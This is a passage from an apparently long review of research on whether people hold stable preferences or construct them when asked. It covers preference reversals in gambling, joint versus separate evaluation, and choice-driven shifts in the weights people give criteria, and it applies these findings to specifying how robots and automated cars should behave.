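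*Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (2026) reports a much longer follow-up, in which 28 people took automated rides in a simulator twice, a year apart, and pressed a lever to show how uncomfortable they felt. Their average ratings on the two occasions correlated at between .62 and .82, which counts against the idea that people make up such reactions afresh each time. But the correlations show only that people who felt more uncomfortable than others the first time tended to do so again. They would be just as high if everyone's discomfort had fallen by the same amount, and they do not show whether anyone would still choose the same driving style.

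### Instructions and corrections instead of demonstrations

*STAGE* (2026), which presents a method for personalised driving, still makes the assumption that Basu and colleagues questioned, that automated driving should closely resemble the experience of driving the car oneself. It also notes that a command such as "drive a bit faster" has no precise meaning. *Drive My Way* (2026) tested style instructions by showing people short clips of conservative, neutral and aggressive driving and asking whether each matched its instruction. This checks whether the system and the viewers understand "conservative" in the same way, but a passenger could agree that a ride was conservative and still find it too slow.

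Another option is to let people correct the car while they use it. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested this with 43 regular users of driver assistance in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. A system controlled the speed on a simulated country road, and drivers could override it with the pedals or by changing its set speed. An adaptive version learned from these corrections after each lap. Where a driver had pressed a pedal, it moved its speed only about halfway towards the driver's, because people tend to react late and overshoot. It learned place by place because earlier research had found that drivers consistently corrected the car in a few particular curves and left it alone in similar ones. A general instruction to slow down in curves would not have captured that pattern.

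The share of driving time with a correction active fell from 55% to 23%, and satisfaction with the car's speed rose from 3.1 to 4.1 out of 5. Everyone tried the ordinary version first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Still, drivers left many of their earlier corrections in place on later laps, which suggests that the corrections were more than momentary preferences.

Corrections are also an imperfect guide to preferences, because people make them only when the car annoys them enough. Suppose a driver would like to take a bend at 80 km/h but intervenes only if the car is more than 5 km/h off. If the car starts at 70, the driver speeds up to 80 and the system moves to 75. If it starts at 90, the driver slows to 80 and the system moves to 85. In both cases the driver then stops correcting it, so the same preference produces two speeds 10 km/h apart. A driver who had no preferred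 speed and simply got used to the car could leave the same record.

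## Gambles that people choose one way and price the other

Someone who draws rules on a warehouse map may not foresee the detours those rules will cause, and passengers who want a car to drive the way they do may not know how they drive. Simple gambles avoid both problems because people can see every probability and payoff. If people still contradict themselves about which gamble they prefer, the reason cannot be missing information about the options.

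Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to produce such a contradiction. In earlier work they had found that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the probabilities, while the prices people put on gambles depended mainly on the sums of money. They therefore paired bets that were worth about the same on average but differed in these two respects. One of their pairs was:

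| | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

The expected value is the average gain per play over many plays. For the long shot it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

### Choosing a bet and then pricing it

In the first experiment, 173 students were shown pairs of bets, each made up of a safer bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They had picked the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they asked more for the long shot they had turned down.

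In a second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay for each bet. The third used real money and only 14 students. They made every choice and named every price three times, and heard their earlier answers before the last round. To give students a reason to state their true prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the student played the bet. For example, a student who valued a bet at 400 points but asked for 550 would miss the chance to sell it for 500.

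| Experiment | Price asked for | Stakes | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players | Selling | Real | 81% | 10% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which people had made that choice. The casino figures come from *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972). Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the game in a Las Vegas casino with a professional dealer. Players bought 250 chips worth between 5 and 25 cents each, and a full game took one to four hours. Seven of the players worked as dealers.

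The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which people had to play or pay to avoid. When people had chosen the bet with a small chance of a large loss, 76% of the time they also offered more to avoid it than to avoid the alternative. This is evidence against the objection that players ask high prices for long shots because they want to keep playing or hope to drive a bargain, since such players would price the unfavourable bets too high as well. The 76% figure is less secure than the 81% for favourable bets, because Lichtenstein and Slovic left out about a third of the responses to unfavourable pairs, in which people had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other. In most of those responses, people had priced the bet with the large loss higher, the opposite of the predicted pricing.

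### Could these be slips?

A person with a stable preference can still choose the wrong bet or misjudge a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic modelled such errors by assuming that a share p of true preferences favour the safer bet in both tasks, and that people slip at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under this model, the data from their three experiments gave values for p(1 − p) of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, all above the maximum possible value of 0.25. A share of p = 0.5 comes closest, but the two kinds of reversal should then be equally common. In the first experiment, they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses.

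One version of the slip theory comes closer to the observed results than this suggests. If everybody preferred the long shot but chose by tossing a coin, the two kinds of reversal would make up about 45% and 6% of responses. But people did not choose at random. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and those who later reversed felt just as strongly as those who did not. In the second experiment, they chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, but only 34% when it carried the smaller one.

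For one pair of bets at the casino, the bet players chose had little to do with the bet they priced higher. According to Slovic, 88% of all players put the higher price on the long shot, and so did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

### Why one ranking cannot produce both answers

In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic give the answers of a student who had chosen Bet B over Bet A three times. Bet B offered 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and Bet A offered 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He priced A at 550 points and B at 400. If u is the value he places on each thing, and his prices are the sums he would find exactly as good as the bets, then

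u(B) > u(A) = u(550 points) > u(400 points) = u(B)

which makes B better than itself. The interviewer turned this into a "money pump". The student agreed to buy A for 550 points, swap it for B, and sell B for 401, which left him 149 points poorer and holding no bet. He saw that this could go on indefinitely. Even so, he did not think A was worth less than 400, and he would not have been happier playing A. Of the 11 students whom the experimenters tried to talk out of their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after the money pump. Two refused to change anything.

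His choice and his prices contradict each other only if his preferences are not circular and his price for a bet is the sum he finds as good as the bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested which of these assumptions fails in a 1990 experiment that Slovic reviews. They offered people a sum between their two prices, say 475 points, and asked them to choose between that sum and each bet. A person who priced Bet A at 550 but would rather have 475 points has overpriced it. A person who prefers A to the 475 points and the 475 points to B, but B to A, has circular preferences. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals, and circular preferences for only 10%.

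People may still have stable preferences despite this result. In nine out of ten reversals, their choices were consistent with one another, so an economist could treat the choices as the true ranking and the prices as a faulty measure of it. Whether that is reasonable depends on why prices misrepresent preferences and whether choices do too.

### Money questions and money answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A 99% chance of $4 is worth nearly $4, so the safer bet needs almost no adjustment, but the long shot needs a large one. In the first experiment, the selling prices of the long shots averaged $3.56 above their expected value, while those of the safer bets averaged 7 cents below it. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half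 of what he could win. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was 7 in 36, he replied that he had thought about the odds when choosing but not when pricing.

The more general explanation is compatibility: an attribute counts for more when it comes in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, and so is the prize. Slovic reports three further experiments that support this:

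- When the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.
- Between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one. No risk is involved here, so the effect doesn't depend on difficulty with probabilities.
- A computer that recorded what people looked at showed that those who reversed had spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

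The remaining 24% suggests that compatibility is only part of the explanation.

Choices are also biased, towards the option that is better on the more important criterion. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Of the people asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Others were given the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. When choosing, people can go by the more important criterion without deciding how much money saving a life is worth, which is easier to do and to justify. Filling in the number forces them to decide. The economist who trusted choices over prices would have to explain why choices are the better measure here.

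A robot's owner might be asked for the longest delay, in seconds, that they would accept for an extra metre of distance, or asked to choose between two routes. If the gambling results carry over, asking for a number of seconds will tend to make time count for more, while asking for a choice will favour whichever criterion the owner thinks more important. The two questions may therefore give different weights even if the owner understands the robot perfectly.

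### Trying to make the effect go away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested the effect in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). As Slovic recounts, they set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics" and listed thirteen possible reasons to dismiss the effect. They paid people according to their decisions, let them say that they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the tasks and for money won during the experiment. They also tested whether people were bargaining, or behaving oddly because psychologists were running the study. The reversals persisted, which surprised them. Other economists then raised the payoffs or put the money on the desk in front of the participants. Reversals became somewhat less frequent in the study with cash on the desk but did not disappear.

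Markets worked better in Cox and Grether (1996), *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, where people bid in a second-price auction. The winner in such an auction trades at the next-best bid, so bidders gain nothing by misstating a value. Reversals appeared in the first round, with and without financial incentives. After five rounds with immediate feedback, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the predicted reversals were no more common than the opposite kind.

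This is the best evidence here for Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, that coherent preferences emerge with practice and incentives. He begins a broader argument in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) by noting that economists study individuals mainly to understand markets and other groups. How people first respond to an unfamiliar task may matter little for that purpose. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but points out that it succeeds in models of bidding, speculation and signalling, and that no rival theory does as much.

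The auction result still doesn't show that bidders discovered their own preferences. When Cox and Grether had people price bets on their own against random offers, the first-round results resembled the auction's but the fifth-round results did not, so repetition cannot be the whole cause. Something about the auction mattered, perhaps what bidders learned from one another's bids. A bidder who moves towards the going price becomes more consistent without learning anything about their own tastes. Penalties for inconsistency have a similar weakness. The student in the interview could have escaped the money pump by lowering his price for A or by switching his choice to A, but neither felt right to him. In experiments by Sugden and his co-workers, violations often persisted despite repeated and paid experience, which also suggests that markets may correct some anomalies but not others.

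### What construction claims

A reversal shows that at least one of two answers does not come from a prior ranking. Slovic goes further and concludes that people often have no such ranking for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and the environment. In one experiment he reviews, people tended to choose better air quality over a better computer but to give the computer a higher cash value, and 41% of people reversed. Most people have never had to put a price on clean air, so it is hard to see which of their answers would be the true one.

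Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who worked with Lichtenstein and Slovic, asked in the title of a 1991 article on eliciting values whether there is "anything there". His answer depends on the question. Fischhoff and colleagues point out that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to work out some answers from their more basic values. People should have ready answers to questions they have already worked through, such as how much more a long-time commuter would pay for a shorter commute. On other questions they still have to work out an answer, and an interviewer who asks only once may get whichever one is easiest to reach.

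### Preferences that wait for the right object

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson objects that experimenters have exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, by designing tasks that bring construction out. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, quote his definition of inherent preferences as stable components or dispositions that people have "even before being tested". Such a preference can lie dormant, as in Simonson's example of a pillow in a shop that he liked at once. A better example, from Kivetz and colleagues, is a child who has never eaten chocolate but may already have a disposition towards sweet food, and will prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. The child could not have stated this preference beforehand, even though it would come partly from a disposition the child already had.

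Many demonstrations of construction in fact rely on stable preferences. Adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of its rivals, makes that rival more popular. As Kivetz and colleagues observe, the decoy can only work if people already agree on which option is worse. They favour combining the two views, and cite a model by Tversky and Simonson in which the value of option x, seen among a set of options S, is

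V(x, S) = v(x) + θ·g(x, S)

Here v is the person's stable value for the option, g is the effect of the other options on offer, and θ sets how much that effect counts. When θ is zero, the person has a fixed ranking. The model turns the dispute into a question of how large θ is, but an experimenter has to assume a form for g before estimating θ.

Simonson's position is harder to test than Slovic's. If somebody likes a new product, a believer in inherent preferences can say that the product revealed a dormant preference. Kivetz and colleagues admit that this is currently difficult to disprove, but defend the difficulty as normal for a young theory. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that constructed preferences can be stable. The chocolate example supports Simonson's claim that experience can reveal a direction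 of preference, but it does not show that the child already has a rate at which they would trade sweetness against, say, portion size.

### What practice does to exchange rates

Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments deal with that rate. They concluded from the study of annoying noises, described in the opening section, that difficult trade-offs stabilise preferences fastest, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They counted how often a student's choices disagreed with the ratings the student gave at the end, and none of their planned comparisons between groups was significant on the total count. Students who had practised on difficult pairs had also done a task much like the one that later measured their stability.

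In a later study, 39 students made 12 choices among sets of three microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power, and then rated all the ovens. Choices disagreed with the final ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. As they went on, students also decided faster and felt surer of how much each attribute mattered. Someone choosing at random from three options would disagree with a strict ranking two thirds of the time, so 49% is still much more disagreement than a settled preference would produce. Even if the weight students gave each attribute had drifted steadily and never settled, their later choices would have matched the ratings better, because they made those choices closer to the time of the ratings.

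Hoeffler and Ariely found that students who started with easy choices, in which one noise was plainly the worse deal, reported stronger preferences afterwards than students who started with real trade-offs. They suggest that the easy choices gave students a false sense of knowing what they wanted. Someone who has only considered cases where a robot could be both quick and considerate may feel just as sure of their priorities.

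In a separate study, 182 students either chose between two products or only read about them, then estimated how important each attribute was to an average student and how far off that estimate might be. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges, though the difference was marginally significant. Because the students weren't estimating their own weights, the result is better evidence about confidence than about preference.

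### Which options fit which account

People seem to have stable preferences about whether they want more or less of a single thing. They want more money and less noise, and they can say so before seeing any options. Simonson's case is also strongest for these preferences, since a disposition towards sweetness or speed can carry over to products a person has never encountered.

The evidence that people construct their preferences when asked is strongest where criteria conflict and are measured in different units, such as probability and money, lives and cost, or air quality and computers. Familiarity with the subject is not enough to prevent this. The casino players who worked as dealers knew gambling well, but even people who know gambling well rarely have to name a selling price for a bet. They probably need experience with the particular trade-off and with the way the question is asked.

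When one criterion clearly outranks the others, people can choose consistently without having an exchange rate between them. A manager who always puts pedestrians first may give the same answer every time until someone asks how many seconds that priority is worth. The road-safety problem suggests that the manager's number will not match the manager's choices.

People most plausibly discover their preferences when they make a decision often and notice the results soon afterwards. A commuter who rides in an automated car every morning gets that kind of feedback about following distance, but someone who writes a robot's rules once and rarely sees it work does not. Even frequent experience may change a preference instead of uncovering it. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of beer, where beginners tend to like light, sweet kinds and experienced drinkers prefer bitter ones. A beginner asked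 how bitter a beer should be can give a sincere answer that they will reject years later, and more careful questioning at the start would not have produced the later answer.

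## Dictionaries and job offers: how comparison changes the weight of a criterion

Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers contradicted themselves when the question changed from choosing between bets to pricing them. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) kept the question the same and changed only how many options people saw. This isolates the effect of comparing options, which people don't do when they write a specification in advance.

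### One dictionary or two

Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and looking for a music dictionary in a used bookshop, with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and named the most they would pay for each, while the rest saw one and believed it was the only one in the shop. *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, gives the average prices:

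| | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everybody knows that a torn cover is worse than an intact one. Students who see only one dictionary therefore price it mainly by its condition, while those who see two can compare the numbers of entries and give them more weight. Hsee calls a criterion hard to evaluate if people cannot tell how good a value is without something to compare it with, even if they understand the criterion itself. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a traveller who knows what $50 is worth but not whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country.

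An engineer who fitted a weighted sum to these prices would find a low weight on the number of entries among students who saw one dictionary and a high weight among those who saw both. The first group may have cared just as much about coverage but been unable to tell from the number of entries whether it was good or poor.

Hsee ran four such studies, with dictionaries, job candidates, televisions and CD players. In each, the difference in how people valued the two options changed significantly when they saw them together. But a true reversal requires people to prefer one option when they see both and the other when they see one at a time, and in every study one of those two preferences was not statistically significant. In the dictionary study, it was the $4 difference between the prices given by students who saw only one dictionary. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that comparison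 changes how much a criterion counts than that it reverses any particular preference.

### Supplying the reference point in advance

If people who see one option lack only a reference point, telling them one should work as well as showing them a second option. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of .003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of .01%. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Half also learned that most players on the market ranged from .002% to .012%. Hsee and colleagues report the average prices:

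| | Alone | Side by side | Alone, range known | Side by side, range known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 discs, .003% distortion | $212 | $228 | $222 | $222 |
| 20 discs, .01% distortion | $256 | $204 | $177 | $186 |

Once students knew the range, those who saw one player named nearly the same prices as those who saw both. Most of the change came from the 20-disc player. Its price fell by $79 among students who saw it alone, because they could now tell that its sound was close to the worst on the market. This is encouraging for anyone who has to write a specification beforehand, because knowing what values were normal was enough for these students to weigh sound quality without comparing players.

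How much the criterion then counts depends on what people learn. In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given a score on an unfamiliar exam. With no other information, students rated an applicant with 1,400 points only 0.7 higher than one with 1,100. When they knew that the average was 1,250, the difference was 2.3, and about three quarters of it came from the increase in ratings between 1,200 and 1,300 points. When they knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the difference was 5.3, more than seven times what it had been with no information.

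Hsee and colleagues also expect a given difference to count for more when the range is narrow. A 20-point difference on a test should matter more to someone who believes that scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who believes they run from 400 to 800. The paper cites earlier research in which this happened only with unfamiliar things. So whoever chooses which range to quote partly decides the weight of the criterion, even if every range they could choose is accurate.

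### When side by side is the worse view

Seeing both options sometimes corrects a mistake. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), some people saw 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, and others saw a smaller amount heaped in a 5-ounce cup. Those who saw the smaller serving would pay more, but people who saw both would pay more for the larger one. People who want ice cream have no reason to pay more for less of it, so the cup misled those who saw only one serving. A replication with 403 people, summarised in *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), again found that people who judged options separately favoured the one with less, though in one of its three studies the effect was less than half its original size. There was weaker evidence that people who saw both options preferred the one with more.

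Other cases have no right answer to check against. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment about a dispute between neighbours, in which one settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each $500. When people saw the two together, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. Seeing both shows people that equality would cost them $100, which is useful, but it may also make them think less about how it will feel to live next door to someone who got more. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that such findings do not show whether either way of evaluating is reliable.

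Seeing a second option can also lead people to use a worse standard. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* explains that people judge a single option against what seems average for its kind, but rely less on that average when they can compare two options with each other. If two robots both stop uncomfortably close to people, the one that stops slightly further away may look considerate.

Comparison may also exaggerate small differences. Anvari and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two experiments on this effect. In the first, people imagined selling different numbers of copies of a book, such as 80 or 160. Those who considered several outcomes together predicted larger differences in happiness than appeared between the predictions of people who each considered one. Because the sales were imaginary, the experiment shows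 that the two sets of predictions differ but not which was accurate. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, records the overall outcome of the two repeated experiments as mixed. The argument is still relevant to robots, because whoever picks the settings sees several options, while the people in the corridor encounter only the one chosen.

### Two job offers

In Hsee's experiments, the weight people give a criterion depends on which options they can see. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak found that weights also shift while a person is deciding, even when the options stay the same (*Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, 2004).

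Their first experiment had 80 students, who imagined that they were about to graduate and were looking for a job in marketing. Before hearing of any offers, they rated how desirable various features of a job were, from −5 to +5, and how much weight they gave to four criteria, from 0 to 8. After five to ten minutes on an unrelated task, they read about two offers from department store chains:

| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
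|---|---|---|
| Office | Private | Cubicle |
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Holiday | Minimal | Generous |

The researchers also varied the location of the two jobs. For half the students, Splendor was in a lively part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and for the other half the locations were swapped. Most of the choices depended on location. When Splendor had the better location, 92% of students chose it, and when Bonnie's Best had it, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. The students then rated the features and the criteria again.

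The students' ratings had shifted in favour of the job they chose. Those who picked Splendor now found private offices and short commutes more desirable, and higher salaries and longer holidays less so. The ratings of those who picked Bonnie's Best moved the opposite way. The weights they gave to office, commute and holiday also shifted, but the weight they gave to salary did not. A lively neighbourhood is a good reason to take a job, but it doesn't change how bad a 40-minute commute is.

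The second experiment tested whether people changed their ratings only to justify a decision they had already made. Simon and colleagues removed the difference in location and told 80 other students to hold off deciding, because another company might buy one of the chains and cancel its new jobs. The students rated everything while they waited, then said which way they were leaning, and rated everything a third time after making a final choice. The researchers multiplied each desirability rating by its weight and combined the results into a score that is higher the more a student's ratings favour Splendor.

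| | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Bonnie's Best | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Chose Splendor | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Those who chose Bonnie's Best had made most of their shift before committing to a choice, while those who chose Splendor had barely moved by then, and the only weight that changed significantly was the one for commuting. In this experiment, therefore, the claim that the shifts come before the decision rests on one of the two groups.

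Later work supports this. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) had some people choose between two snacks by rating both at once, so the ratings themselves were the choice. These ratings were already further apart than the ones people had given earlier.

### How a choice can change its own reasons

In a weighted sum, the weights and ratings determine the score, and the score determines the choice. Simon and colleagues propose that influence also runs backwards. In their account, called constraint satisfaction, the mind works like a network with a unit for each feature and each option. Features and the options they support strengthen each other, and rival options weaken each other. For example, a good location makes Splendor slightly more attractive. That makes its private office and short commute seem better, which makes Splendor more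 attractive still, while Bonnie's Best and its salary seem worse. The process repeats until nothing changes, and by then one option usually looks clearly better.

Small changes are enough. Carpenter, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making*, give a hypothetical example of somebody who starts out leaning slightly towards Splendor:

| Criterion | Weight | Rating of Splendor | Weight × rating |
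|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 4 → 5 | +3 → +4 | 12 → 20 |
| Commute | 2 → 3 | −1 → 0 | −2 → 0 |
| Salary | 3 → 2 | −2 → −1 | −6 → −2 |
| Holiday | 2 → 1 | −1 → 0 | −2 → 0 |
| Total | | | 2 → 18 |

No weight or rating moves by more than one point, but Splendor's score rises from 2 to 18. Carpenter and colleagues think people shift their weights and ratings partly for relief. They found that conflict between criteria was unpleasant, and that people whose ratings shifted became less physically aroused, as measured by skin conductance. People would welcome this relief just as much if their new weights were wrong.

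Lee and Holyoak take a more favourable view of these shifts, suggesting that people were refining rough estimates. In their study, larger shifts went with faster, more confident and more consistent choices. People would also become faster and more confident if they were talking themselves into a choice. Greater consistency fits refinement better, though it doesn't rule out a bias towards whatever a person already slightly preferred.

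Another objection to this whole line of research is that random noise in people's ratings can look like a change in preference. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, attribute this objection to Chen and Risen. Suppose someone really values one snack at 62 and another at 58, but happens to rate both at 60. They choose the first, then rate the snacks again at 62 and 58. The gap has grown by four points, though what they value hasn't changed. Chen and Risen found such apparent shifts even in people who chose after both sets of ratings, when the choice could not have caused them. Later studies found larger shifts when the choice came between the ratings, so noise seems to explain only part of the effect. Noise also poorly explains the first job experiment, where the location the researchers assigned, rather than the students' existing tastes, decided about four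 choices in five.

### How long the new weights last

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the job choice with 28 students and had them rate everything again a week later. On average, their desirability ratings favoured the job they chose by 0.41 before the offers, 0.95 just after choosing and 0.10 a week later. The ratings from before the choice were therefore closer, on average, to the ratings a week later than those from just after it. If choosing changed people's weights permanently, each answer to a robot's question would alter the preferences that the next question was meant to measure.

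The weights recovered less completely. Before seeing the offers, students gave an average weight of 5.7 both to the criteria that favoured their eventual choice and to those that counted against it. Just after choosing, the averages were 5.9 and 4.57, and a week later they were 5.16 and 4.75. Only the ratio matters for ranking options, and it rose from 1 to 1.29, then fell to 1.09. Most of the shift had gone, but with 28 people it is hard to say whether the rest was a lasting change or chance.

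A second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, measured desirability ratings again after 10 to 15 minutes. Simon and colleagues report that the shifts had disappeared in three of the four groups. The exception was the 63% of students who chose Bonnie's Best over Splendor. For that pair of jobs, the average advantage of the chosen job had hardly fallen, from 0.97 to 0.90.

Part of the fading may come from the wording. Only the questions asked just after the choice named the company, as in "At Bonnie's Best, you will be given a medium sized cubicle". Someone who had just decided to work there might rate the cubicle more favourably because it came with the rest of that job, then return to their usual opinion when the questions no longer named the company. Simon and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it could move every feature in the predicted direction. Some students'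 ratings stayed shifted after the original wording returned, which suggests that this doubt is at least partly justified.

Findings from other studies differ on how long such changes last. Lee and Holyoak found that ratings of snacks moved only partway back after the choice. In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, people's liking for smells they had chosen was still higher after a week, and in one experiment their liking for smells they had rejected was still lower. This held even when they had chosen before smelling anything, so the choice could not have reflected an existing preference. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports no effect on the attractiveness of faces after two weeks, but cites another study in which changes lasted more than two years. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to people or when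 people keep returning to the decision. Both are likely for someone who lives with a new robot.

The shift distorts people's choices less than their ratings. In the follow-up, students mostly chose the job that their first ratings already slightly favoured, and the shift widened its lead. A system that records only which option a person picked may therefore learn the right ranking, but one that also asks how strongly they feel, or what each criterion is worth to them, will learn the inflated margin. Weights may also shift before a person decides and so affect the choice itself, particularly when the options start out nearly level, and an active learning system is most likely to ask about such options.

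### A stopping distance alone and beside another

Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever someone steps in front of it, and a building manager has to choose between two settings. With the first, it stops 0.6 metres from the person and an average delivery takes four minutes. With the second, it stops 1.2 metres away but drives more slowly, and an average delivery takes five. The manager knows that a colleague on foot needs four minutes, but she doesn't know what a good stopping distance is. If she saw only the first setting, she might give it 7 out of 10, and if she saw only the second, she might give it 5 for being slower than walking. When she sees them side by side, she notices that the second leaves twice as much room, and she reverses the scores.

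An engineer could follow what happens by asking her, at four different times, for the longest extra delay per delivery that she would accept for the additional 0.6 metres. The answers here are invented:

| When she answers | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Before she has any reference point | 20 seconds |
| After learning that similar robots stop 0.5 to 1.3 metres away | 70 seconds |
| Just after choosing the second setting | 100 seconds |
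| A week later | 75 seconds |

The rise from 20 to 70 seconds came from information and is most naturally seen as an improvement. Her first answer was sincere, but it would have given the robot a weight she would soon reject. The further rise to 100 seconds came with the choice and had mostly disappeared a week later. The second setting adds 60 seconds per delivery, which is within every limit she gave except the first, so the choice was sound. But if the system immediately asks whether she would accept 85 seconds for the same extra distance, she will say yes, although a week later she would refuse. Asking on another day would avoid this mistake if her weights fade as most of the students' desirability ratings did.

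Even her answer of 70 seconds depends on what the engineer told her. If he had said that robots stop anywhere from 0.5 to 3 metres away, 0.6 metres would have seemed a smaller improvement, and she might have said 40. The value of extra distance also depends on its purpose. If it prevents collisions, it is worth having whether or not anyone notices it, just as the larger serving contains more ice cream whatever the size of the cup. But if it is meant to make people comfortable, it is worth little when they would notice it only by watching both settings together.

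If her answer had stayed at 100 seconds after a week, the engineer would not have known whether she had discovered what distance was worth to her or whether making the choice had lastingly changed how much she valued it. To find out, he could adapt the trick with the job locations. He could recruit many managers and give the wider setting a quieter motor for half of them and the narrower setting the quieter motor for the rest. Motor noise has no bearing on the value of distance, so if the first group still valued distance more than the second group did a week later, their choices must have changed the weight.

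## Listing one's objectives before deciding

The students who chose between Splendor and Bonnie's Best weighed criteria that the researchers had picked, but someone who writes a specification has to think of the criteria first. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how completely people can do this for decisions that matter to them. Participants listed their objectives, meaning anything they wanted the decision to achieve, and left out about half of those they later called relevant.

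### What the students left out

Participants in all three studies wrote down the objectives they thought relevant to a decision. They then ticked the relevant items on a longer list the researchers had compiled and, where they could, matched these to the objectives they had written. A ticked item without a match counted as an omission.

In the first study, 62 full-time MBA students imagined choosing a business school, which all of them had done recently. In the second, 70 executive MBA students did the same task but ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In the third, 28 students who were looking for a summer internship had a week to think, got a reminder partway through, and could ask other people for ideas.

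| Average per person | Business school, MBA students | Business school, executives | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on the full list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Omitted | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues summarise this as an omission of nearly half, though the averages come to slightly more than half in each study.

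They also report that the internship students rated the objectives they had omitted almost as important as those they had listed, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. But people were better at recalling their top priorities than these averages suggest. In the first study, people omitted 1.4 of their top five objectives on average, compared with about 2.8 if importance had made no difference. Only 10% missed their most important objective.

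Among the executives, 35% had failed to list the objective they later ranked highest. Bond and colleagues think the week's delay made the rankings more accurate, because people no longer favoured the items they remembered writing. But the delay may also have made the rankings less reliable, and an objective that comes top partly by chance is more likely to be one the person had not thought of.

### What ticking an item proves

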